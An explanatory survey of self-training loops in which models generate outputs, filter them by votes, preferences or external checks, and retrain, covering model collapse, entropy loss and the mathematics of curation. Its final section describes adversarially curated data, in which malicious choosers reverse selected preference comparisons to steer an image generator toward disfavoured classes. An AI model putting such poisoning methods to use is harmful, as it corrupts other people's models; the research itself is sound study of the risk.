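# Repeated filtering of model outputs and self-training without external grounding

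## How a generate, filter and retrain loop works

A generative model is a program that learns from a large collection of text, images or other data and produces more of the same kind. Developers increasingly train these models on model output as well as human work. Usually the model produces many outputs, a selection step keeps some of them, and developers train the next version on those. This cycle, or filter loop, can run many times and costs far less than paying people to write examples.

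The effect of the filtering is less clear. If no step of the loop compares an output with anything outside the model, repetition might still raise quality, or it might only increase the share of outputs that were already common or well liked. Mathematical analysis can show where a loop must end up if its assumptions hold, and training experiments can show whether real models go there within the few rounds that anyone has run. Studies of the web and public datasets can show whether such loops exist outside the laboratory and how large they are, but they rarely isolate a cause.

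### One round, on one problem

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution at random, one token at a time. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and raising the temperature makes its answers more varied.

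Suppose a middling model is asked what remainder 2^10 leaves when divided by 7. The correct answer is 2. In the generate step, the model attempts the problem 32 times (the counts here are invented): 12 attempts end in 2, 15 end in 4 because the exponent is off by one, and 5 end in something else. In the select step, a verifier, which is whatever accepts or rejects an output, compares each final answer with the answer key and accepts 12. The retain step turns the accepted attempts into a training set, perhaps with a limit on how many come from one problem. The retrain step is fine-tuning, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the kept solutions more probable.

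Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran this procedure on PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. They sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics questions. They kept solutions with the right final answer, but at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. Because this filter checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning also passes.

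The selection has a simple formula, which *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) states for the general case. Every answer a gets a score s(a) between 0 and 1, answers below a threshold τ drop out, and the rest share the probability that remains:

p_new(a) = p_old(a) / Z if s(a) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Z is the acceptance rate, here 12/32. Dividing by Z does not change the proportions among the accepted solutions. If nine of the twelve correct solutions use a shortcut and three use long division, the ratio is still three to one after filtering, so in theory a right-or-wrong filter does not favour the more common of two correct methods. But real loops use finite samples. A method that turns up once in a thousand attempts has about a 3% chance of appearing among 32, and if it doesn't appear, it can't be included in the training set.

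*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a loop from filtering model output only once, as many developers do. The distinction matters because in a loop, the model produced by the first round generates the second round's attempts. The new model may solve a problem on which all 32 earlier attempts failed, adding a correct solution to the training set for the first time. But it is also more likely to repeat a wrong solution that the verifier accepted in round one, so the next pool contains more copies of it.

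Singh and colleagues measured what repeating the loop added. On unseen MATH problems, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%. Repetition therefore improved scores more than extra data alone, but only by a point or so. Repeat runs would have shown how much of that was noise, but the researchers say of a related experiment that these were too expensive. On APPS, a set of programming problems about a third the size of MATH, the second round lowered test scores even as scores on the training problems kept rising, which they suspect was overfitting. They also restarted every round from the original model instead of the latest one, which limits how far errors can accumulate. Continuing from the latest model gave similar results on APPS but clearly worse results on a separate programming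 test.

### Rewards, KL divergence and entropy

Reinforcement learning does the same job in smaller steps. Each sampled output gets a numerical reward, and the optimiser adjusts the model after every batch to raise the average reward. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Gap* that filtering with fine-tuning and one common form of reinforcement learning both multiply the probability of each output by a weight that depends on its score, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to 1. A filter gives a weight of 1 to the outputs it keeps and 0 to the rest. The reinforcement learning version uses exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from an earlier model.

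That penalty is a KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The KL divergence of the new model p from the old model q is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the old model splits its answers 50/50 between two options and the new one splits them 90/10, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't a true distance. It measures only how much the model has changed, so a new model with a very low divergence can still make all the same mistakes as the old one.

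In the remainder problem, the same model and formula give very different results depending on the reward. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for every attempt that ends in 2, right answers rise from 38% of attempts to 62% at the optimum. If the reward instead goes to the most frequent answer among the model's own attempts, a scheme known as majority-vote reward, the wrong answer 4 rises from 47% to 71% and the right one falls from 38% to 21%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that an actual training step moves only part of the way to that optimum, but it does move in that direction. Moving probability onto outputs the model already favours is called sharpening.

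Entropy, the average surprise of a draw, −Σ p(y) log p(y), is the usual measure of how spread out a model's outputs are. A model that splits 50/50 between two outputs has an entropy of 0.69, and one that splits 90/10 has an entropy of 0.33. Training logs usually report entropy per token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents one run of a search agent in which it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped trying alternatives.

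Rewards can raise entropy as well as lower it. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation in which the change in entropy depends on how the rewards correlate with the model's existing probabilities. Rewarding an output that was already likely narrows the distribution, and rewarding a rare one widens it. Narrowing is a problem when it discards correct answers that happened to be rare, but low entropy isn't a fault in itself, since a model that is certain and correct also has it.

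To see that kind of loss one needs two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples, counting the c correct ones and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 50 correct samples out of 200, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 about 95%. Two models can share a pass@1 and differ completely on pass@k. Imagine one that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, and another that solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At ten attempts the first is still at 50%, and the second is at 99.9%.

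Researchers rely heavily on this comparison because a rise in pass@1 alone may only mean that the model more reliably produces correct answers it could already produce sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. However, Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned model stayed ahead at every k they tried, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts after adding teacher guidance on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

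### What does the selecting

Selection signals fall into four kinds.

| Signal | Rule for keeping an output | Which of the 32 attempts stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything stays | All 32, including 20 wrong ones |
| Internal signal | The model is confident in it, most of the model's own samples agree with it, or the model itself grades it highly | With a majority vote, the 15 that end in 4 |
| Human preference | A person likes it better, or a model trained on people's choices predicts so | Perhaps the clearest write-ups, whatever they end in |
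| Outside check | It agrees with something the model does not determine: a known answer, a program that runs, a proof checker, a measurement | The 12 that end in 2 |

Most research on model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity over repeated rounds, began with the setting in the first row. The second and fourth rows differ in whether the selection depends on the facts. If the remainder really were 4 and the model were unchanged, an answer key would select different attempts, but a majority vote would select the same ones.

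He et al. make nearly the same distinction, between intrinsic and external rewards. Yang et al. instead classify majority votes as heuristic rewards, and group a model grading itself with a stronger teacher grading it. They also use "self-improvement" for any loop that runs without continuing human labour, even one with a separate verifier, so a loop described this way may or may not have an outside check.

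Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt each. They then drew 100 attempts per problem and submitted only one. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token, an internal signal, solved 44.5%, while choosing an attempt that passed the problem's tests solved 77.5%. The experiment involved no retraining, and the last figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the outside check because the same tests were used to select and grade the attempts. Still, the attempts included a correct program for more than three quarters of the problems, and selecting by the model's own confidence achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

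Some signals don't fit neatly into a single row. A stronger model used as a judge is external to the model in training, since its verdicts don't shift when that model changes. But its verdicts are still a model's opinions, and an error that both models share will pass. Song and colleagues add that a model at the frontier has no stronger model to judge it.

He and colleagues count a text corpus as external, for instance when a model is rewarded for correctly predicting the next words in existing documents. These documents stay fixed while the model changes, but they record what people wrote, so the reward also favours widespread mistakes. A corpus that contains earlier model output is also not fully independent of the model.

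Fresh human data can do a lot to stabilise the loop, even though it normally isn't used to test or select outputs. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs and their tastes shift with what they see. If the model trains only on those picks, an output with an early advantage ends up dominating. With enough reference data mixed in, the loop settles at the same outcome wherever it starts.

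The row a human expert belongs in depends on what the expert does. A mathematician who works through a proof line by line provides an outside check, but the same mathematician provides a preference when choosing the nicer of two proofs at a glance.

### Three meanings of quality, two of popularity

"Quality" in this literature can mean correctness, closeness to the real distribution (the mix of things found in genuine data), or being liked. Training optimises for whichever of these the score tracks. The score is often only a stand-in for the intended quality, and is usually called a proxy reward.

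*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that selecting images by preference can move a generator's output away from the real distribution. Its experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally large classes, and repeatedly retrained a generator on the images it produced that scored highest on preference. Airplanes were the most preferred class, and the generator produced more and more of them. A sharp picture of an airplane is a good image and scores high on preference, but each extra one moves the collection further from the real distribution, in which one image in ten is an airplane. Mixing in real photographs moved the proportions back toward those of the real data.

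Inspecting images one at a time would not have caught this. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning. When outputs narrow to a small high-scoring region, every metric that grades them individually looks fine. Similarity to a correct answer is also an unreliable measure of correctness. Chen and colleagues found that programs that failed their tests often matched the reference solution's wording better than programs that worked.

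Popularity can also mean two things. It can mean frequency among the model's own outputs, as with the wrong answer 4, which can win a majority vote without anyone liking it, or approval by people, as with the airplanes. These are separate quantities at first, because people can prefer a rare output. But a loop that selects by preference makes whatever people approve of in one round more frequent in the next, and after enough rounds it is no longer possible to tell from the outputs alone which kind of popularity came first.

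## Loops with no filter: theory and experiments

The baseline for judging a filter is a loop that keeps every output. Researchers first studied this loop because they worried about developers training models on text scraped from the web, some of which is now written by models. An unfiltered loop can lose information even when every step works perfectly, and how much it loses depends heavily on what happens to the old data.

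### How rare outputs disappear

Suppose each new model gives every output exactly the share it has in the training set. The loop still loses information, because every training set is a finite sample. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 samples. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back.

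Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that rare outputs tend to vanish first in this process and that the losses continue until a single output remains. Each output's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so even an output that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of ending at 100%.

Resampling doesn't favour any output. If an output starts with a 1% share, its average share over many repetitions of the whole loop stays at 1%. In any single repetition, though, its share drifts by chance until it reaches 0 or 100% and stays there. Population geneticists call this genetic drift. A majority-vote reward, by contrast, pushes toward the most common answer in every round.

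The drift can be very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a loop takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word with 1,000 occurrences should last about a hundred times as long as one with ten.

Real models add errors of their own. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps. Without other errors, this would add error only in the first round, because the next model could fit that single curve exactly. The training procedure can also introduce errors, and a neural network can give some probability to outputs that never occur in real data. Those outputs then enter the next training set, and the next model learns them as if they were real.

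### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, makes the rate of loss easy to calculate because it has only two parameters: a mean and a variance, which measures spread. Each round draws n numbers from the current curve and fits a new curve to them. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the parameters that make the sample most probable. For the variance this means averaging the squared distances from the sample's own mean. The sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate comes out slightly too small on average:

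E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variance is left on average with n = 100, and about 90% with n = 1,000.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the average variance at 100% of its starting value. Even so, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, as do Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and multiplying by many such factors usually shrinks a number even if each averages 1. For example, a number that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of where it started. The average stays at 100% because the variance grows a lot in a few runs, while it shrinks in most. With n = 100, the typical run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the correction,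 and about 13% without it.

Each round also shifts the mean by a sampling error, and later rounds can't correct the shift because they have no access to the original data.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Shumailov and colleagues' main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, then gave it each block of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on that dataset, generated another, and continued for nine rounds. They repeated the whole experiment five times.

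The researchers scored the models by perplexity on real text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is effectively choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced it from 115 to 34. Training later models only on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, according to the researchers. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data every round, the degradation was minor. By the ninth round, a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

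This experiment is an imperfect test of the theory. The researchers generated text by beam search, which keeps track of the five most probable continuations and outputs the best, so every round favoured likely text over rare text even before training. Taking the prompts from real articles and using real validation data to choose which model to carry forward probably slowed the decline. Later models wrote more text to which the original model assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some that it would almost never have produced, so the output did not simply narrow. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the language-model results as only early signs of collapse.

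The same preprint reports clearer cases in smaller models. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, was trained on handwritten digits and then on its own output. After 20 rounds, its images looked like a blend of all the digits. A mixture of two Gaussians, refitted each round to 1,000 of its own samples, was visibly wrong by round 50 and had shrunk almost to a point by round 2,000.

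Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators, starting each model from scratch. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, on handwritten digits. They measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones cover. When each model trained only on its predecessor's output, both measures fell within five rounds. The generated faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger every round.

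The researchers attribute the decline to finite samples, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The face dataset holds 70,000 photographs, and a bell curve refitted to that many samples each round would lose less than a hundredth of a percent of its variance in five rounds. The comparison is rough, because an image model has far more parameters and can lose information faster. Still, a regular pattern that strengthens every round looks more like the network's own error feeding back into its training data than sampling error, and the researchers suggest that the pattern may come from the generator's architecture.

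Their result on biased sampling is the most relevant to filtering. Image generators usually have a setting that makes pictures more typical and better-looking but less varied, and the researchers treat picking the best images by hand as another form of the same bias. With this setting, precision held steady or rose over the rounds, while recall fell faster than it did without the setting. After ten rounds, the digits generated without it were illegible, while those generated with it were still realistic but showed each digit in nearly the same form every time.

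They also tested two loops that included real data. Keeping the original dataset in every round only slowed the decline. Adding new real data every round let the loop settle at a stable level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In one simulation with 100 real and 900 generated samples a round, models that started from 100 and from 1,000 real samples ended up equally accurate. Modest amounts of generated data helped, because they carried information from earlier real samples that the loop had since discarded. With biased sampling, though, too much generated data gave worse results than training on the new real data alone.

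### Replacing old data or keeping it

The most dramatic results above come from loops that discard each round's data. Developers can keep that data, and old web pages mostly stay up when new ones appear.

The bell curve shows how much this changes. Suppose the variance σ² is known and each round estimates only the mean. If new samples replace the old ones, every round adds an expected squared error of σ²/n, so after t rounds the total is tσ²/n and keeps growing. If the samples instead go into a pool, and each round refits to the whole pool, the samples from round t make up only 1/t of it. Their sampling error then counts for 1/t as much, or 1/t² once squared, and the total is

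(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

which never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round, however long the loop runs.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a bound of this kind for linear regression, and Dey and Donoho (2024) studied how widely the same limiting behaviour holds across statistical models. The result requires that the original data stay in the pool and, as *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) points out, that the amount of synthetic data grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so training on all of it takes more compute each round. Shumailov and colleagues had already tested pooling on a bell curve in their 2023 preprint. Fitting to the entire pool kept the errors several times smaller than replacement did, but the estimates varied considerably when they fitted to a fixed-size sample from the pool.

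Alemohammad and colleagues' face generator got worse even in the loop that kept the original photographs and accumulated the synthetic images from all earlier rounds. This does not necessarily contradict the bound, because a bounded error can rise for many rounds before it levels off, and the experiment covered only about six. Accumulation "avoids collapse" only in the sense that it can limit the damage. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* notes that such loops level off at a performance no better than that of the first model, which was trained only on real data.

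According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Bertrand and colleagues found that a model repeatedly fine-tuned on a mix of real and generated data can also avoid collapse if the proportion of generated data is low enough.

### What counts as collapse

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use the term for several different things, and that the more alarming predictions rest on assumptions real training doesn't meet.

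Whether a loop has a problem depends on which definition is used. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which the model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. Alemohammad and colleagues instead define the problem as growth in the expected distance from the real data over successive rounds. The accumulating bell curve has this problem because its error rises every round, even though the total increase is tiny.

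*Context Collapse* (2026) argues for looking at what happens in almost every run instead of the average over runs. The bell curve with the corrected variance estimate supports this view, because its variance stays constant on average but falls to zero in practically every run.

"Bounded error" can also mislead, because the error can stay bounded even when the model loses all its variety. If each round refits the bell curve by maximum likelihood and discards the old data, the variance eventually vanishes, the mean stops moving, and the model produces the same number every time. Yet the expected squared distance from the original (the squared error in the mean plus that in the standard deviation) levels off at 2σ². The accumulation result is reassuring because its bound is only about 1.64σ²/n, which is more than a thousand times smaller with 1,000 samples a round.

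### Fresh data, down to one point a round

Work from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on contaminated training, in which each round mixes new real data with generated data and nobody knows which is which. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that this case had received little theoretical attention, although it is closest to how developers collect text. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) analyse it in *From Collapse to Improvement*, using a simple model that predicts the next token. They find that ordinary training on the mixture can avoid collapse, and under some conditions recover the true distribution, even if no one tries to remove the synthetic text. The share of real data can shrink over time if the sample sizes are suitable.

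Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, which *Physical Review Letters* published in May 2026, report a more surprising result: a single real data point in each round can be enough. They study exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the Gaussian, the coin flip and the Poisson distribution for counts. With only self-generated data and maximum likelihood, these models collapse in the sense that they end up able to produce only a few possibilities. If each round adds m points from the true distribution q, the parameters θ keep moving but settle into a stable pattern. The long-run probability of finding them at a given value is proportional to

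exp(−2m × D(q‖p_θ)),

where D is the KL divergence and p_θ is the model with those parameters. The loop therefore spends most of its time near the truth.

This formula doesn't depend on the amount of self-generated data. One real point among a million generated ones works as well as one among a thousand, because a larger generated sample reduces both the real point's influence and the random error that this influence has to offset.

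Preventing collapse in this sense is much weaker than recovering the truth. For a bell curve with known variance σ² and one real point per round, the formula gives a long-run squared error of σ²/2 in the mean, the same as estimating the mean from two real observations. Saving the real points and averaging them after a thousand rounds would give a squared error of σ²/1,000.

Jangjoo and colleagues also tested priors, which are built-in preferences for some parameter values over others, and found that whether they prevent collapse depends on the model. A prior alone prevented collapse in one of their models, but with the Poisson distribution the loop still collapsed to zero until they added real data.

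It is unclear how much of this applies to large networks. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that such networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime. Fresh data may also fail to cancel an error that recurs every round. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines diffusion models that train on a mixture of new and generated samples. It finds that truncation, which means stopping a process early when the exact theory runs it to the end, is enough to make the models drift away from the real data. The simple models are probably right about the direction of change, since a finite sample can miss rare cases whatever model learns from it, but their timescales are much less reliable. Sampling error alone would take an enormous number of rounds to seriously damage a model trained on billions of words, while the effects of a systematic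 flaw in the network or the sampling method can appear within five rounds.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds a case in which repeated training on generated data settles on a well-structured dataset instead of degrading. The networks it analyzes are linear, so they too are very different from a language model.

### Convergence without any retraining

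Outputs can become less varied even when the models stay fixed. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. LLaVA's description of each picture, at most 50 words long, became the prompt for the next picture. They ran this cycle 100 times from each of 100 deliberately varied prompts at each of seven temperature settings, for 700 runs in total.

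One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents and ended with an ornate red room with no people in it. Most of the change happened within about 20 rounds. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made consecutive descriptions differ more, but the runs ended with much the same scenes. The researchers also tried all 16 pairings of four image generators with four describers, including Stable Diffusion XL and LLaVA. They ran each pairing 40 times, and these runs also converged on clusters of similar images.

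The figure of 12 groups is somewhat doubtful because the clustering method used a rule of thumb to set the number. When the researchers analysed each temperature separately, they mostly found between 15 and 20 groups, which is odd if the whole collection contains only 12. Some of the groups are also broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery", so the paper's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" goes too far. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that the loops soon lost most of their starting content and drifted toward a limited set of familiar scenes.

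The 50-word limit probably contributed. A short description leaves out most of a picture, and the generator has to fill the gaps with something plausible, usually something common in its training data. Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have amplified the effect. They tried longer descriptions but couldn't compare the results, because their similarity measure behaves differently on texts of different lengths.

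In an earlier experiment, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the loss depends on the subject of the image. From round 10 onward, fewer than 40% of the images that had started with a toilet or a fire hydrant still showed one, while people, trains, elephants and apples were more likely to remain. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies repeated use of a fixed language model on its own text and finds nothing that rules out an increase in sentence diversity, so loops of this kind do not necessarily reduce diversity.

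Elgammal (2026) concludes in *Visual elevator music*, a commentary that Fortune ran in January, that homogenisation begins before retraining and that retraining would amplify it. The first point fits the experiment, at least for loops that alternate between pictures and short captions. The second is plausible, since training on the final images would expose a model to far more lighthouses than the original prompts called for, but Hintze and colleagues didn't retrain any models, so their experiment can't confirm it.

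## Theory of filtering by preference, vote or confidence

In an unfiltered loop, an output's share of the total rises or falls by chance. With a filter, the outputs it favours gain share in every round. Most of the results below assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly and that samples are unlimited, which keeps the mathematics fairly simple. They show which outputs a filter moves a model towards, but don't include the further losses that finite samples cause.

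### Picking one output out of several

Image generators such as Midjourney show users four pictures per prompt and let them pick one to enlarge. Datasets built from such picks already exist. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if each new model trains only on the outputs people picked from the previous one.

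In their analysis the model draws K outputs, and the chooser picks output x_i with probability

exp(r(x_i)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))],

where r(x) is a number for how much the chooser likes x. If only two outputs are on offer and one has an r that is 1 higher, the chooser picks it 73% of the time.

When K is large, the sum in the denominator hardly varies from one draw to the next. It is always close to K times the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs. An output also has K chances to appear in the draw, so the two Ks cancel, and the next model's distribution is

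p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(r(x)) / E_t[exp(r)],

where E_t is the average over the current model's outputs. Each round multiplies every probability by exp(r) and rescales, so after t rounds the distribution is proportional to p_0(x) × exp(t × r(x)).

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the first model's probabilities by exp(r/β), which matches the effect of t rounds of retraining on picks when β = 1/t. Ten rounds should therefore have the same effect as one full run of preference training with β = 0.1. Ferbach and colleagues find this surprising, since nobody in the loop writes down a reward or sees the rejected outputs. The penalty for moving away from the first model also gets weaker with every round, even though nobody decided to weaken it.

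Suppose half of a model's outputs have r = 1 and the other half r = 0. With a very large K, the share of outputs with r = 1 rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. After one round, it reaches 68% with K = 4 and only 62% with K = 2. A small K slows the loop because no output's share can grow by more than a factor of K in a single round, but the share with r = 1 still approaches 100%.

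That destination is the set of outputs with the highest r that the first model could produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the total probability of all other outputs goes to zero, provided the first model gives this set positive probability. Outputs within the set keep their original proportions, as they do with a right-or-wrong filter.

A language model usually gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, so the set of outputs it "could produce" literally includes every masterpiece ever written. Under the formula, an output that starts with a probability of 10^-30 and has an r one point above all others would become as probable as all the others combined in about 69 rounds. In practice nobody would ever sample it, so filtering can only favor the best output that appears in the samples.

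### When each round adds new variation

The limit also depends on the assumption that each model copies its training data exactly. Real models make errors, and their errors are new outputs for the filter to choose from.

In this example, the outputs again follow a bell curve. In each round a filter keeps the top half of them, and the next model fits a bell curve to those but adds an independent error with standard deviation s to each output. The filter reduces the variance and the errors increase it, so the variance settles at about 1.57s². The average then rises by s every round without limit, so the loop is not confined to what the first model could do.

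*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a theory of selection for image generators, adapted from the genetics of traits such as height. In its theorem, selection shifts the average of a trait at a steady rate while the trait's variance stabilises. The trait here is the amount of fine detail in a picture. Selection comes from guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the picture follows the prompt, rather than from people choosing pictures.

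When Stable Diffusion was repeatedly fine-tuned on its own pictures, low guidance made the pictures blurrier each round, and high guidance produced garish colours and repeating patterns. The best guidance setting in between was 2.5 for drawings of Pokémon and 1.5 for photographs of faces. Given a suitable selection rule for each setting, the theory reproduces how the amount of fine detail changed. At both extremes, the pictures got worse and fell outside the range of the generator's original ones. A loop that isn't confined to the first model's outputs can move away from them in any direction, depending on its filter.

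### How quality moves when the filter rewards something else

Nothing in the derivation says what r measures. It is whatever makes the chooser choose, which might be accuracy, prettiness, length, or agreement with the chooser's own opinions. A little algebra shows what happens to any other property q of the outputs when the loop selects on r:

new average of q = E[q × exp(r)] / E[exp(r)] = E[q] + Cov(q, exp(r)) / E[exp(r)].

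Geneticists know this as a form of the Price equation. The covariance is positive if outputs with a high q also tend to have a high r. A round of filtering therefore raises quality if quality and score are positively correlated among the outputs the model currently produces, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. The formula is the same whether the score comes from inside or outside the model, but the source affects how likely a positive correlation is.

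If q is exp(r) itself, the covariance becomes a variance, and the average of exp(r) grows by its variance divided by its current average. For a finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same kind:

growth per round ≥ (K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest score the first model can reach. The more the outputs differ in score, the faster the average improves. But the improvement uses up the differences, so the variance goes to zero and progress stops.

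The covariance between score and quality can change sign over repeated rounds. Suppose a model's answers are 60% useless, 39% good, and 1% charming but mostly wrong, with qualities of 0, 1 and 0.2 and preference scores of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Average quality rises from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.74 in the first two rounds, because good answers displace useless ones. Charming answers then take over, and quality falls to 0.69, 0.53 and 0.37 in the next three rounds, on its way to 0.2. The average score rises in every round. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report, correctly on that evidence, that filtering by preference works.

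### Bias in the picks, and what real data does about it

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures, and the choice rule kept 2,500 for retraining. The scores came from a separately trained classifier that correctly labels about 92% of real test pictures. When the score was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds, as expected.

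The more informative test scored each picture by the classifier's confidence in the most likely class. Although this score doesn't specify a class, the numbers of pictures in the ten classes became increasingly unequal as the average score steadily rose. Ferbach and colleagues attributed this to the classifier being more confident about some classes than others. A small difference of that kind would have little effect in a single round of filtering, but it compounds over repeated rounds.

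Precision, or realism, rose in these runs, but the overall distance from the real collection got much worse, which the researchers attribute mostly to the uneven classes. Three repeat runs gave very similar curves, so chance is unlikely to explain the result, though a classifier chooses much more consistently than a crowd of people.

Adding two real pictures for every curated one kept the classes roughly even, and the average score rose for a while and then levelled off. According to the theory, if curated pictures make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of pictures users choose among, no output's share can exceed a fixed multiple of its share in the real data. With K = 2 and two real pictures per curated one, the multiple is 2, so airplanes could grow from 10% to at most 20%, however long the loop ran. With K = 4, the bound only holds if curated pictures make up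 less than a quarter of the data.

In the example with two equally common kinds of output, a very large K and the same two-to-one mixture, the liked kind settles at about 60% instead of 100%. The bound gives no guarantee for a K this large, even though the loop still settles, so it is conservative. Mixing does not bring the model back to the real distribution either. Ferbach and colleagues show that even a model that starts at the real distribution moves away from it when people like some outputs better than others. The loop ends at a compromise, and the proportions of the mixture determine how far it shifts towards what people like.

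### Choosers who want something else

Some of the choosers may be trying to harm the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* adds a fraction φ of malicious users with a score of their own, r̃, and imagines a company that pays them to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. For large K, the growth in the honest users' average exp(r) becomes

(1 − φ) × Var(exp(r)) / E[exp(r)] + φ × Cov(exp(r), exp(r̃)) / E[exp(r̃)].

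If the two scores agree on the whole, the covariance is positive and the loop still converges on what honest users like best, but this is no longer guaranteed if the scores conflict.

Outputs can still converge on one kind when the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose again that outputs come in two kinds, and that 20% of choosers have the opposite preference from the rest, equally strong. The kind that the other 80% prefer still rises to 100% of outputs, but more slowly. Both kinds survive only if the minority exceeds about 27% of choosers. Below that level, a consistent minority's preferred kind disappears, whether the minority are saboteurs or ordinary people with unusual taste.

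The results were worse for the honest users in the same paper's experiments. On CIFAR-10, these users preferred the classes in label order, from airplanes (most preferred) to trucks (least preferred). An algorithm selected 20% of the recorded comparisons between pairs of pictures to do the most damage, then reversed them. The generator then produced mainly horses, ships and trucks, the three least preferred classes. Reversing a random 20% did far less harm, although the results varied a lot between runs.

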